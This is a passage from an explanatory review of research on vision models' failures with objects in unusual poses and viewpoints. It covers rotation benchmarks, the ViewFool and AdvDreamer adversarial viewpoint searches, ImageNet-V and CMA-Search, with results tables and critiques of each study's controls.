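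The drop of 40 to 45 points also comes from older networks, dating from 2012 to 2018. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, note that newer models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did significantly better on ObjectNet.

### Turning one object at a time

Abbas and Deny, whose test supplied the previous section's figures for newer networks, changed only the angle of each rendered object. They placed each of 17 objects upright, on two backgrounds that suited it and on plain grey, and turned it through a full circle about each of three axes in steps of 2°. For a truck, they left out rotation about the vertical axis, which gives only ordinary views.

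They had started with about 30 objects and kept those that ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time within 10° of upright. Like the screening by Alcorn and colleagues, this selection favours objects that start close to perfect accuracy, so accuracy may drop further than it would for a typical object.

Across the 38 networks, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points when the objects were not upright. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5 points. All the networks did worst at about 90°. At that angle, the best network labelled a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine. It also mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when the hammer was out of sight, as a person would.

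Classifiers probably do worse at 90° than at 180° because an upside-down truck still shows its familiar outline, while a truck tipped onto its nose shows the camera its roof or underside. Those views are rare in photographs, so the training data may lack them, but they also contain less of what distinguishes one vehicle from another. Comparing results across angles is not enough to separate these two explanations.

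### Bigger training sets

The amount of training data made the clearest difference between networks. Those trained on about a million ImageNet images had the lowest accuracy on unusual poses, and those trained on 14 million did better. The best had trained on 300 million images (Noisy Student) or 3.6 billion (SWAG, which learned from Instagram pictures and their hashtags). Larger collections presumably include more overturned and tilted objects, so this pattern fits the idea that the failures come from gaps in the data.

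The networks differed in more than their training data, though. Two Noisy Student networks, one with 480 million parameters and one with 66 million, learned from the same 300 million images, but the smaller one did no better than many networks trained on 14 million images. SWAG had 12 times as many training images as Noisy Student and still did not beat the larger Noisy Student network. CLIP, trained on 400 million images, did worse than the size of its training set would suggest, which Abbas and Deny connect to its not being fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. They did not measure how many odd poses the large datasets contain, so the link between dataset size and missing views remains an inference.

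CLIP classifies an image by choosing among written descriptions, so users can write descriptions that allow for objects in odd positions. Abbas and Deny tried 12 descriptions containing words such as "flipped" and "upside-down". These helped a little on the unusual poses but did worse than ordinary descriptions on upright objects.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* found that two more recent models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, were still brittle on unusual poses, though Gemini 1.5 was very robust.

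### Rotated pictures and rotated objects

Noisy Student's training included random changes to the pictures, among them rotations and shears. This is cheap because software can rotate any photograph. Abbas and Deny tested what it achieves by comparing three kinds of rotation:

| What turns | What the camera sees |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | The same view of the object, with the background turned too |
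| The object, within the plane of the picture | The same view of the object, on an upright background |
| The object, about one of its own axes | New surfaces, on an upright background |

The Noisy Student networks were very robust when the whole picture was rotated, but less robust in the other two cases. The best networks generally did worst when the object turned about its own axes. Rotating a photograph of a truck never shows the truck's underside, so it gives the network no training examples of that view.

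The strongest networks did better when the background turned with the object than when the object turned alone. Most weaker networks did better with the background upright, probably because they were using the road or room as a clue. Removing the natural backgrounds helped only the strongest networks. Abbas and Deny conclude that an upside-down object above an upright road confuses these networks because the two do not belong together. Training on rotated pictures would not prepare them for this, since rotating a picture turns the object and background together.

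Objects in the world can also be both tilted and far away. Abbas and Deny found that, for most networks, multiplying the accuracies on each change alone predicted the accuracy on both together. By this rule, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 90% of shrunken ones should be right on 72% of objects that are both. Each additional difficulty then lowers accuracy further, even if none is severe. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) released *3DB*, a software library for studying such interactions. It renders photorealistic scenes for testing vision models and lets researchers combine analyses that earlier groups ran separately.

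To see whether their findings applied to real objects, Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos of 10 kinds of object, filmed by people walking in a circle around each one. They compared the networks' accuracy on these frames with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on the video frames, on average, and four of the networks trained on very large datasets had nearly the same accuracy on both.

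The drop is small because walking around a bench does not show how it would look if it had fallen over. For a system that sees only upright objects, 5.2 points is probably a better estimate of the drop than 29.5.

### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

If missing views cause the failures, training a network on those views should help. It is less clear whether the network needs to see every object from every side, or can learn what a side view looks like from one object and apply it to another. Madan, Henry and colleagues tested this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), using convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes Inception-v3 and ResNet.

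One experiment used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Six kinds of vehicle seen from six directions make 36 combinations. The researchers withheld six combinations from training, with each vehicle and each direction appearing exactly once among them. They trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 30 but kept the total number of images the same, so training on more combinations meant fewer images of each. They repeated this with 15,000 renders of five car models and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

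In every case, training on more combinations improved the networks' results on the withheld ones. It also made the networks slightly worse at new images of the combinations they had trained on, which were now a harder and more varied set. The group checked that the improvement did not come simply from the training angles being closer to the withheld angles.

The networks had to name both the object and the direction, and the main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies. A network that correctly names 90% of the objects and 40% of the directions scores 60%. The combined score rose consistently, but the separate accuracies did not always, so the result is less clear for recognition alone.

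Using two separate networks, one for the object and one for the direction, worked much better on withheld combinations than one network with shared layers. Madan and colleagues looked for the reason in the networks' individual units, usually called neurons. A useful unit for recognising a car model should respond strongly to that model and equally strongly from every side. The group measured this with

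$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S \times I}$$

Here â is the unit's average response to its preferred car and ā its average response to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values a_max and a_min are its highest and lowest responses to the preferred car across the directions. If a unit averages 0.8 for a Ford Thunderbird, ranging from 0.7 to 0.9 across the directions, and 0.2 for other cars, then S is 0.6, I is 0.8 and Γ is about 0.69. A unit that responded only to the front of the Thunderbird would have a much lower I.

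Typical values of Γ rose as the networks saw more combinations, and they were higher in the separate networks. Accuracy followed the same pattern, but this correlation does not prove that these units cause the improvement.

The experiment supports the view that pose failures come from missing data, since more varied training data improved results even with the number of images held constant. But every direction in the test had appeared in training on some other vehicle, and all the vehicles were upright, so the experiment does not show how the network performs at angles entirely absent from its training data.

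### How much variety closes the gap

Ibrahim and colleagues varied more factors on a much larger scale. They rendered about 7 million images of 54 kinds of object, with 50 models of each, over photographic backgrounds. They could change the pose, background, size, position in the frame and colour of the light, and chose one standard value for each to imitate ordinary photographs.

They took 11 networks pretrained on large image collections and trained them on the 54 classes using standard views only. They used both linear evaluation, which trains only a new final layer, and fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. Then they tested the networks on held-out objects, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

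| What changed | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Pose caused by far the largest loss. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that networks cope well with changes that pixel operations can imitate during training. Shifting a photograph imitates a change in the object's position, and changing its colours imitates a change in lighting, but no pixel operation imitates turning a solid object.

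The group also concludes that fine-tuning makes networks less robust, because fine-tuned networks lost slightly more accuracy on average across the five factors. For pose, their accuracy fell from 82.7% on standard views to about 33% on other poses, while that of the other networks fell from 72.3% to about 30%. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in both cases, but much more on standard views, so whether it reduced robustness to pose depends on whether one measures the drop or the remaining accuracy.

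More pretraining data helped here too, but only slightly for pose. Four of the network designs came in two versions, one trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images and one on 14 million. Averaged over the four, the larger set reduced the loss for pose by about 3 points under either method. This effect looks much weaker than the one Abbas and Deny found. One possible reason is that their networks kept the classes they had learned from large collections, which included some odd poses, while these networks had to learn new classes from standard views alone. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP lost a comparable amount when Ibrahim and colleagues tested it with no further training, and so did a version trained on 2 billion captioned pictures.

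When every training object appeared in some varied images, the losses shrank as the share of varied images grew from 5% to 95%. Even at 50%, the losses for pose and size were still quite large. Variety therefore helps, but it takes far more than a collection of ordinary photographs is likely to contain.

When only 5% of the objects varied, the loss for position and for lighting rose to nearly 40 points, although both had caused almost no loss before. The losses came back down only when roughly half of the objects varied. Finally, the group varied only half of the 54 classes. For the classes kept in standard views, they report a loss of 60 points for pose, compared with 50 when no class had varied. The loss was 46 points instead of 6 for position, and 50 instead of 3 for lighting. Only classes very similar to the varied ones did better.

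The networks may have learned a shortcut. In the training images, every object in unusual light or in an unusual pose belonged to one of the 27 varied classes, so a network could learn that anything unusual must be one of those 27 and misclassify unusual objects from all the other classes. The lighting figures make this more likely than a failure to carry knowledge of rotation from one class to another. The networks could already recognise objects in coloured light, and a little extra training on other classes should not have taken that ability away. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the shortcut explanation.

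If the explanation is right, the same thing may happen with ordinary photographs. People often photograph toys and shoes lying at odd angles, but seldom buses. A network trained on such pictures could learn that an object on its side is probably a toy or a shoe, so more pictures with the same imbalance might not help it recognize a bus on its side.

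## ViewFool: finding camera viewpoints that fool classifiers on real objects

Alcorn and colleagues could search for bad poses only where someone had already made a 3D model of the object, and most objects have no such model. Dong and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, Beihang University and the company RealAI, made the models themselves, from ordinary images. They presented their method, ViewFool, in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It has three stages:

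1. Photograph an object about 100 times from different sides.
2. Fit a neural radiance field (NeRF) to the photographs. This is a neural network from which a computer can render the object as seen from new positions.
3. Search the camera's positions and angles for viewpoints at which the renders fool a classifier.

If the object is real, the researchers can then photograph it from that viewpoint and check whether the images also fool the classifier.

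### Rendering an object from photographs

The network in a NeRF takes a point in space and a viewing direction. It returns a colour and a density, which says how much light the point blocks. To colour one pixel, the renderer sends a ray from the camera through that pixel and combines the colours of N points along the ray:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\tau_i \delta_i}, \qquad T_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i} \tau_j \delta_j}$$

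Here c_i and τ_i are the colour and density at point i, and δ_i is the distance to the next point. α_i is the share of light that the point blocks, and T_i is the share that gets past the points in front of it. Suppose a ray passes three points where τδ is 0.1 (almost empty air), 2 (the object's surface) and 1 (just behind the surface). Their colours get weights of 0.10, 0.78 and 0.08, so the pixel mostly shows the surface.

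Training adjusts the network until its renders match the photographs pixel by pixel, which requires the camera's position for each photograph. For real objects, Dong and colleagues estimated these positions from the photographs themselves, using a program called COLMAP. The typical pixel error was about 6% of the brightness range for a typewriter keyboard, which has a lot of fine detail, and about 0.7% for a letter opener. Fitting one object took about 6.5 hours on a single graphics card, and the search took another 4.5 hours.

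### Searching for a region instead of a point

R(v) is the picture that the NeRF renders from the viewpoint v, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss L is the cross-entropy again, but this time for the correct label, so it is large whenever the classifier gives that label a low probability, whatever label it gives instead. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution p(v) over viewpoints that solves

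$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p(v))$$

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from the distribution. The second is the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, multiplied by a weight λ. With the first term alone, the distribution would shrink to the single viewpoint with the highest loss, because an average can never exceed the largest value. With the entropy term, a wide region where most views fool the classifier scores higher than one isolated view with slightly higher loss.

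The entropy reward is small at λ = 0.01, the value Dong and colleagues used in most experiments. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its entropy, so doubling all six standard deviations adds 4.16 to the entropy and 0.042 to the objective. The wider spread therefore raises the objective overall if it lowers the average loss by less than 0.042, for example from 4.60 to 4.56. At either loss, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 1%.

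The group wanted a region of viewpoints rather than a single one, partly because a person holding a camera cannot hit an exact position. Flaws in the NeRF may fool the classifier at one exact viewpoint but are unlikely to do so throughout a region. The group also expected wide regions to transfer better to other classifiers.

An ordinary normal distribution would sometimes put the camera outside the limits within which people can recognise the object. ViewFool therefore draws a number u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converts it:

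$$v = a \tanh(u) + b, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The constant a is half the width of the permitted range, and b is its midpoint. One of the three angles may vary from 20° to 160°, so a is 70 and b is 90. A draw of u = 0.5 gives 122°, u = 3 gives 159.7°, and no draw can reach 160°. The second angle may vary by 30° either way, and the third covers the full circle. The camera starts 4 units from the object and can shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and 0.5 along the other two.

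This leaves 12 numbers to adjust: a mean and a standard deviation for each of the six viewpoint numbers. The distribution has one peak and treats the six numbers as independent, so each run finds one region of viewpoints that fool the classifier, although an object may have several. The group suggests rerunning the search from other starting points or using a more flexible distribution.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

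A NeRF is differentiable, so backpropagation can in principle compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the camera's position. This takes a lot of memory, because the program has to keep its intermediate results until it has traced the loss back through them. Rendering an image of 400 by 400 pixels with 128 points per ray takes about 20 million evaluations of the network, and Dong and colleagues report that backpropagating through them needs more than 300 GB of graphics memory, while the cards they used have 24 GB.

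They used an evolution strategy instead, which tries random viewpoints near the current one and moves towards those that worked best. For each of k samples, the program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for each viewpoint number, sets u = μ + σε, renders the picture and records the loss L. The gradients of the average loss are then approximately

$$\nabla_\mu \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i\,\sigma\varepsilon_i, \qquad \nabla_\sigma \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i\,\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon_i^2 - 1)}{2}$$

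For example, suppose one viewpoint number has σ = 0.5 and two samples, one at ε = 1 with a loss of 4 and one at ε = −1 with a loss of 2. The first formula gives (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so the mean moves towards the first sample. In the second formula, a high loss far from the mean (ε above 1 or below −1) widens the distribution, and a high loss close to the mean narrows it.

The entropy term has a closed-form gradient, so it requires no rendering. It encourages the distribution to spread out and pulls the mean back from the edges of the permitted range, where tanh would squash the distribution.

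ViewFool used 50 samples per step for 100 steps, or 5,000 renders per object, at roughly three seconds per render. The renderer can process each image in pieces and discard the intermediate results, which solves the memory problem. The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so an attacker could use it without knowing the classifier's inner workings.

### A hundred synthetic objects

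The main test used 100 textured 3D models from BlenderKit, an online library, rather than real objects. The group chose objects that people recognise easily and classifiers name accurately from ordinary viewpoints. For each object, they fitted a NeRF to 100 renders and ran the search. The targets were ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The table shows each network's error rate.

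| Viewpoints tested | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the limits | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Drawn from the learned distribution | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF render | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, "real" image | 91% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues call the centre of the distribution the optimal viewpoint, although the search does not check whether it is the worst viewpoint in the region for the classifier.

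The "real" images cannot be photographs, because none of these 100 objects exists outside a computer. They are almost certainly renders of the original 3D models rather than of the NeRF copies. The group implies this when describing a smaller test on ten videos of everyday objects. The search fooled ResNet-50 on all ten NeRF copies, but the group could not obtain real images from the viewpoints it found because there were no original 3D models. The drop from 98% to 91% therefore shows that flaws in the NeRF copies caused some of the errors, a net seven objects out of 100, but it does not show how well the viewpoints work with a camera.

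The entropy term seems to have helped. Without it, ResNet-50 was wrong on 87% of the "real" images instead of 91%, and ViT-B/16 on 77% instead of 88%. But each percentage point is one object, and the group ran the experiment only once because of the resources it required, so ResNet-50's four-point difference could easily be chance.

The comparison with random viewpoints is uneven because the random figure is an average over 100 viewpoints per object, while the search used 5,000 renders to find one centre. The group does not report how often the worst of many random viewpoints fooled the network. Since more than half of the random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50, a few dozen random tries would probably find a failure for most objects. Unlike random tries, the search finds a whole region where nearly nine views in ten fail. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation of the full-circle angle was 21.6°,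 compared with 4.6° without the entropy term, and the failure rate over the distribution was only about three percentage points lower. The wider regions also remained more effective when the group randomly shifted the camera by up to 10% of each permitted range, which is 36° for the full-circle angle.

ResNet-50 was wrong on 19% of the images used to fit the NeRFs and 54% of the random viewpoints, so the limits allow considerably stranger views than those images showed. Some renders at the centres show objects flipped over, and others show them from straight above.

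The wrong answers at the centres were often confident. Of the 100 labels printed beside these renders, about two thirds have a confidence above 0.5 and about a third above 0.9. Wrong answers in Alcorn and colleagues' random search were typically much less confident. ViewFool lowers the probability of the correct label without optimising for confidence in any particular wrong one, so the high confidence is a by-product.

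Other runs restricted how the camera could move. The centre viewpoint fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of the objects when the camera could only shift, and on 96% when it could only rotate. Another run fixed the two angles that determine which side of the object faces the camera, so the search could only tilt, shift and zoom the picture. It still fooled the network on 85% of the objects, which suggests that many failures don't require showing an unfamiliar side. However, the fixed side may itself have been difficult to classify, and the paper gives no failure rate for it before the search.

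### Do the viewpoints fool other networks?

The group tested viewpoints from the learned distributions on nine other networks. The table shows how often six of them were wrong.

| Network | Viewpoints found against ResNet-50 | Viewpoints found against ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer-B | 90.37% | 85.72% |
| VGG-16 | 86.52% | 82.83% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.00% | 78.73% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.07% | 77.45% |
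| DeiT-B | 69.35% | 69.45% |
| Swin-B | 59.62% | 59.01% |

Viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled most of the other classifiers most of the time. The others included convolutional networks (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121), transformers (DeiT-B and Swin-B), and MLP-Mixer-B, which is neither. Dong and colleagues conclude that all these designs share the weakness.

ViewFool does not report how often these nine networks fail at random viewpoints, so these results lack a baseline, as do the transfer results for rendered poses. If VGG-16 fails at random viewpoints about as often as ResNet-50 does, the search added about 30 percentage points to its failure rate. Swin-B's 59.62% is only a little above ResNet-50's 53.98% failure rate at random viewpoints, but Swin-B is a stronger network and probably fails at fewer random viewpoints.

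### Eight objects and a phone

For the physical test, the group used two warplanes, a school bus, a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. They set the objects on white paper, so the planes and the bus were presumably toys. They took 100 photographs of each object with a handheld phone, fitted a NeRF and ran the search against ResNet-50. Then they filmed the object from around the viewpoint the search found and tested 100 frames of each video.

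| Object | Frames that ResNet-50 got wrong |
|---|---|
| School bus, keyboard, shoe, first warplane | 100% each |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| Second warplane | 81% |
| Orange | 0% |

The search succeeded on seven of the eight objects. The network labelled the render of the school bus "harmonica" with a confidence of 0.996. It gave the same label to the four frames that the group shows, but with confidence between 0.39 and 0.69. The network labelled the pineapple "plate", perhaps partly because of the white paper. One of the wrong labels for the keyboard was "space bar", which is a separate ImageNet class even though a space bar is part of a keyboard.

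The orange probably resisted the attack because it looks much the same from every side, like the soccer balls in Alcorn and colleagues' random search. But roundness doesn't always protect an object. In the synthetic test, ResNet-50 misclassified a green apple as a tennis ball in both the NeRF render and the "real" image.

This test matters more than the synthetic one for anyone who uses a classifier with a camera, because its final step involves no rendering. It shows that searching a NeRF can find viewpoints that fool a classifier on the actual object, even when a person only roughly reproduces them. Its main weakness is that the group did not film the same objects from random viewpoints as a control, and ResNet-50 might have failed about half the time on those too. Frames from one video also resemble each other, so the 800 frames amount to only eight cases.

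In a second set, the group photographed a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in their usual surroundings, without the white paper. ResNet-50 misclassified all four, labelling the street sign "cinema" and the traffic light "canoe". The group shows sample pictures for these objects but no failure rates.

### ImageNet-V and its selection effect

Running the search for every new classifier would take about 4.5 hours per object, so Dong and colleagues published a fixed test set, ImageNet-V. It has 10,000 images on a white background, 100 for each of the 100 synthetic objects. The viewpoints come from the distributions that ViewFool learned against ResNet-50. The group chose ResNet-50 because viewpoints found against it transferred better to other classifiers than those found against ViT-B/16.

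They tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V and on 10,000 images of the same objects from ordinary viewpoints. Most had 70% to 80% accuracy on the ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, at 49.85%, was a large transformer trained with MAE, a method in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Swin-L was second at 47.40%. Larger networks tended to do better than smaller ones of the same design. Training against small pixel changes did not help much, and neither did AugMix or DeepAugment, two popular methods of varying the training pictures.

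ResNet-50's score means little, because the group selected the images to fool it. Its failure rate over the learned distributions was 88.79%, so it should score about 11%. The other 39 classifiers are tested on viewpoints that are bad for ResNet-50, not on a random sample or on the worst viewpoints for each classifier, so their scores depend partly on how closely their weaknesses resemble ResNet-50's.

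This could distort the ranking in favour of networks unlike ResNet-50, such as transformers, but the transfer results suggest that the distortion is small. The transformers DeiT-B and Swin-B failed almost exactly as often on viewpoints found against ResNet-50 as on those found against ViT-B/16, another transformer. If resemblance to the target mattered a great deal, they should have done much worse on the ViT-B/16 viewpoints. Whichever network was the target, MLP-Mixer-B and VGG-16 did worst and these two transformers did best. ViT-B/16 was also more accurate than ResNet-50 at random viewpoints, which involve no selection. The selection makes the scores much lower than they would be for typical views, but it probably does not explain why transformers do better.

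The choice of objects also limits the set. Four of the 100 are studio couches and three are street signs. The group acknowledges that the set has no animals or other objects that change shape.

### Scores since 2022

Later results exceeded the 50% ceiling. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP and several models of the same type in *Omniview-Tuning*. The table compares four of these models with image networks of the same size.

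| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 75.4% | 60.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 79.6% | 71.5% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.1% | 77.3% |

The smallest OpenAI CLIP model in the comparison still scored 44.5% on ImageNet-V. The highest score, 79.3%, came from a version of MetaCLIP that Ruan and colleagues trained further on many views of each object. The original MetaCLIP scored 66.4% on ImageNet-V+, a larger successor to ImageNet-V.

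The four models are within about 4 points of each other on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 17 points apart on ImageNet-V. Differences in their training pictures are an obvious possible cause. OpenCLIP learned from 2 billion pictures and MetaCLIP from 2.5 billion, several times as many as OpenAI's CLIP. Yet OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are nearly 12 points apart on ImageNet-V, so which pictures a collection contains may matter more than how many. But the models' training methods also differ, and nobody has counted the unusual views in each collection.

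The newer scores may be inflated for two reasons. Choosing among fewer class names is easier, so the scores are comparable with those from 2022 only if both were measured with the same list. The images are also those that fooled ResNet-50, a 2015 design. MetaCLIP's worst viewpoints may be different, and finding them would require a new search against the newer models.

### Searching from a single photograph

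Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, ran such a search against vision-language models, which take images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Several members of the group had also worked on ViewFool. Their method, AdvDreamer, needs one photograph of an object instead of about 100, and it moves the object instead of the camera:

1. One program cuts the object out of the photograph and another fills in the background behind it.
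2. A 3D reconstruction network guesses the object's full shape from the single view.
3. The program turns, shifts and resizes the reconstructed object.
4. An image-generating network puts the object back into the scene with suitable shadows.

According to the supplement to the conference version, *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), the object could turn through a full circle about one axis but only 20° and 10° either way about the other two. It could be scaled to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size.

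AdvDreamer's search works much like ViewFool's but has a different objective. Many vision-language models have an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and is trained so that these match the numbers for a suitable caption. AdvDreamer measures how closely the altered picture matches "a photo of a" followed by each name in a list of objects, turns these similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and tries to lower the probability of the correct name. It therefore attacks the image encoder, a component that many models share, whatever task they perform.

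The objective also rewards natural-looking pictures, in place of ViewFool's entropy term. To measure naturalness, Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network on about 120,000 images that GPT-4o had scored for realism and physical plausibility and volunteers had checked. The network's scores were within one point of human scores, on a five-point scale, for 68% of test images. At each step, the search takes the ten samples that match the correct name worst, keeps the five most natural-looking and moves the distribution towards them. It also learns which movements work well together, while ViewFool treats all six numbers as independent. Fifteen steps take about 17 minutes per photograph.

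The group tested the models on 300 photographs for each task. The table shows two models' accuracy in naming objects and two others' accuracy in answering questions.

| Model | Original photographs | Random poses | Learned distribution | Its centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (naming) | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 (naming) | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (questions) | 68.6% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
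| GPT-4o (questions) | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

GPT-4o's image encoder is not public, so the group searched against a CLIP encoder from OpenAI and showed GPT-4o the resulting images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 25 points, but random poses account for 19 of them and the search for only 6. The pattern is similar for LLaVA-1.5. The main finding for question answering is that almost any pose change this method produces hurts accuracy, and searching makes it somewhat worse. Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect model errors, because moving an object can change the right answer to a question about where it is.

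A larger problem is that every altered picture, including the random ones, has passed through a 3D reconstruction and an image generator. The reconstruction has to fill in the sides of the object that the photograph does not show, and if it does this badly, a model may fail because the object looks wrong. The group does not report the obvious control, which is to send the photographs through the same process without turning the object. One of their comparisons suggests that distortions contribute to the failures. Without the reward for natural-looking pictures, the search lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on the learned distribution to 48.6% instead of 54.0%, and the pictures scored much worse for realism.

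The gap between results over the learned distribution and at its centre supports the same conclusion. OpenCLIP's accuracy averaged 54.0% over the distribution but was only 18.0% at the centre. The gap was much smaller for ViewFool, with failure rates of 88.79% over the distribution and 98% at the centre. Ruan and colleagues take the gap as a sign of extremely vulnerable points. But they also argue that searching over a distribution is safer because flaws in the generated pictures are unlikely to fool a model consistently, and by that reasoning the average is more trustworthy.

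To check that the poses themselves cause errors, the group reproduced them with 12 real objects and filmed 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP had named all 12 objects correctly in ordinary photographs and none in the generated pictures. In the videos it was right 51.3% of the time. About half the effect survived in real footage, which supports the claim that the poses matter but also shows how much the generated pictures exaggerate their effect. Accuracy varied greatly between objects, as listed in the supplement. OpenCLIP named the shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5%, but the water jug in none, the trash bin in 0.4% and the fire truck in 1.0%. As in the ViewFool test, there is no video of the same objects in random poses for comparison.

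The supplement also compares AdvDreamer's images with earlier collections on the classes they share, and the table shows how often three models were wrong.

| Pictures | OpenCLIP | Qwen-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet photographs | 23.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| ViewFool | 45.4% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| AdvDreamer | 82.0% | 41.6% | 38.4% |

The ViewFool viewpoints that defeat ResNet-50 rarely fooled GPT-4o, released in 2024. AdvDreamer's pictures fooled it more than a third of the time, probably in part because AdvDreamer chose its poses to fool image encoders of the kind that newer models use. On the group's measure of naturalness, AdvDreamer's pictures scored above ViewFool's but below the ObjectNet photographs.

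Ruan and colleagues built MM3DTBench from the most difficult pictures. The test has 215 generated and filmed images, with questions about the main object. They tried 13 vision-language models on it, first with four answers to choose from and then without. GPT-4o did best, at 69.3% with choices and 47.4% without. Claude 3 scored 35.8% with choices, where guessing would give 25%, and 24.2% without. All 13 models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones. The test also has no matching set of the same objects in ordinary poses, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the pose.

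Searches of this kind can also vary lighting. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, 2025) attacked vision-language models by changing the lighting in images, and significantly reduced the performance of models such as LLaVA-1.6.

Changes of viewpoint also affect vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot arm. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), an earlier evaluation, LIBERO-Plus, found that moving the camera cut the success rate of such models from over 90% to below 30%. The paper attributes this to the models working from flat images without information about the camera's position, which leads them to overfit to the camera positions used in training. Those tests shifted the camera without searching for the worst position, so a search like ViewFool's might well find positions where the success rate is even lower.

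## CMA-Search: failures inside a known training distribution

ViewFool and AdvDreamer may have fooled networks only because the training photographs contained few views like the ones they used. To rule that out, researchers need to know exactly which views a network could have learned from. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, knew this because they rendered every training image themselves and drew the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges.

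Madan had earlier led the experiment that withheld some combinations of vehicle and direction from training. This time the group trained and tested networks on the same ranges, withholding nothing, then searched inside those ranges for images that the networks got wrong, using a method they named CMA-Search.

### A distribution with known limits

The group took 40 models in each of 11 categories from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D objects, and rendered 1,000 images of each model. That makes 440,000 images, which the paper rounds to half a million. Every object had the same plain material, so the networks could not tell categories apart by colour or texture. Ten numbers describe the camera:

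| Setting | Numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | any direction, 0.5 to 8 units from the object |
| Point the camera looks at | 3 | depends on the camera's position |
| Which way is up for the camera | 3 | −1 to 1 each |
| Width of the lens's view | 1 | 35° to 100° |

Each image also had one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers: three for its position, three for the point it faces, two for its height and width, and three for its red, green and blue intensity.

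All directions around the object were equally likely, so the training set had no canonical pose. The networks saw objects from below as often as from above, and upside down as often as upright. An image is in-distribution if every setting falls within its training range, which is easy to check.

An image can be in-distribution and still look unlike anything in the training set, because the training images sample the distribution sparsely. Seven of the ten camera parameters are independent (three for position, three for orientation and one for the lens). A thousand images spread evenly over these seven parameters would cover fewer than three values of each (2.7⁷ ≈ 1,000), even without varying the lighting.

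The ranges also include some very poor views. If an object is one unit long, a camera 8 units away with a 100° lens captures a scene 19 units wide, so the object takes up about 5% of the picture's width. A camera half a unit away with a 35° lens captures only about a third of the object.

### From a correct image to a failing one

CMA-Search relies on an existing evolution strategy, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Like ViewFool's optimiser, it needs only the network's output. The search begins with an image that the network classifies correctly:

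1. Use the image's ten camera numbers as the centre of a normal distribution.
2. Draw a batch of candidates from the distribution, render them and classify the renders.
3. If the network gets any of them wrong, stop and return that image.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by how little probability the network gives the correct category, and use the best ones to update the distribution.
5. Go back to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

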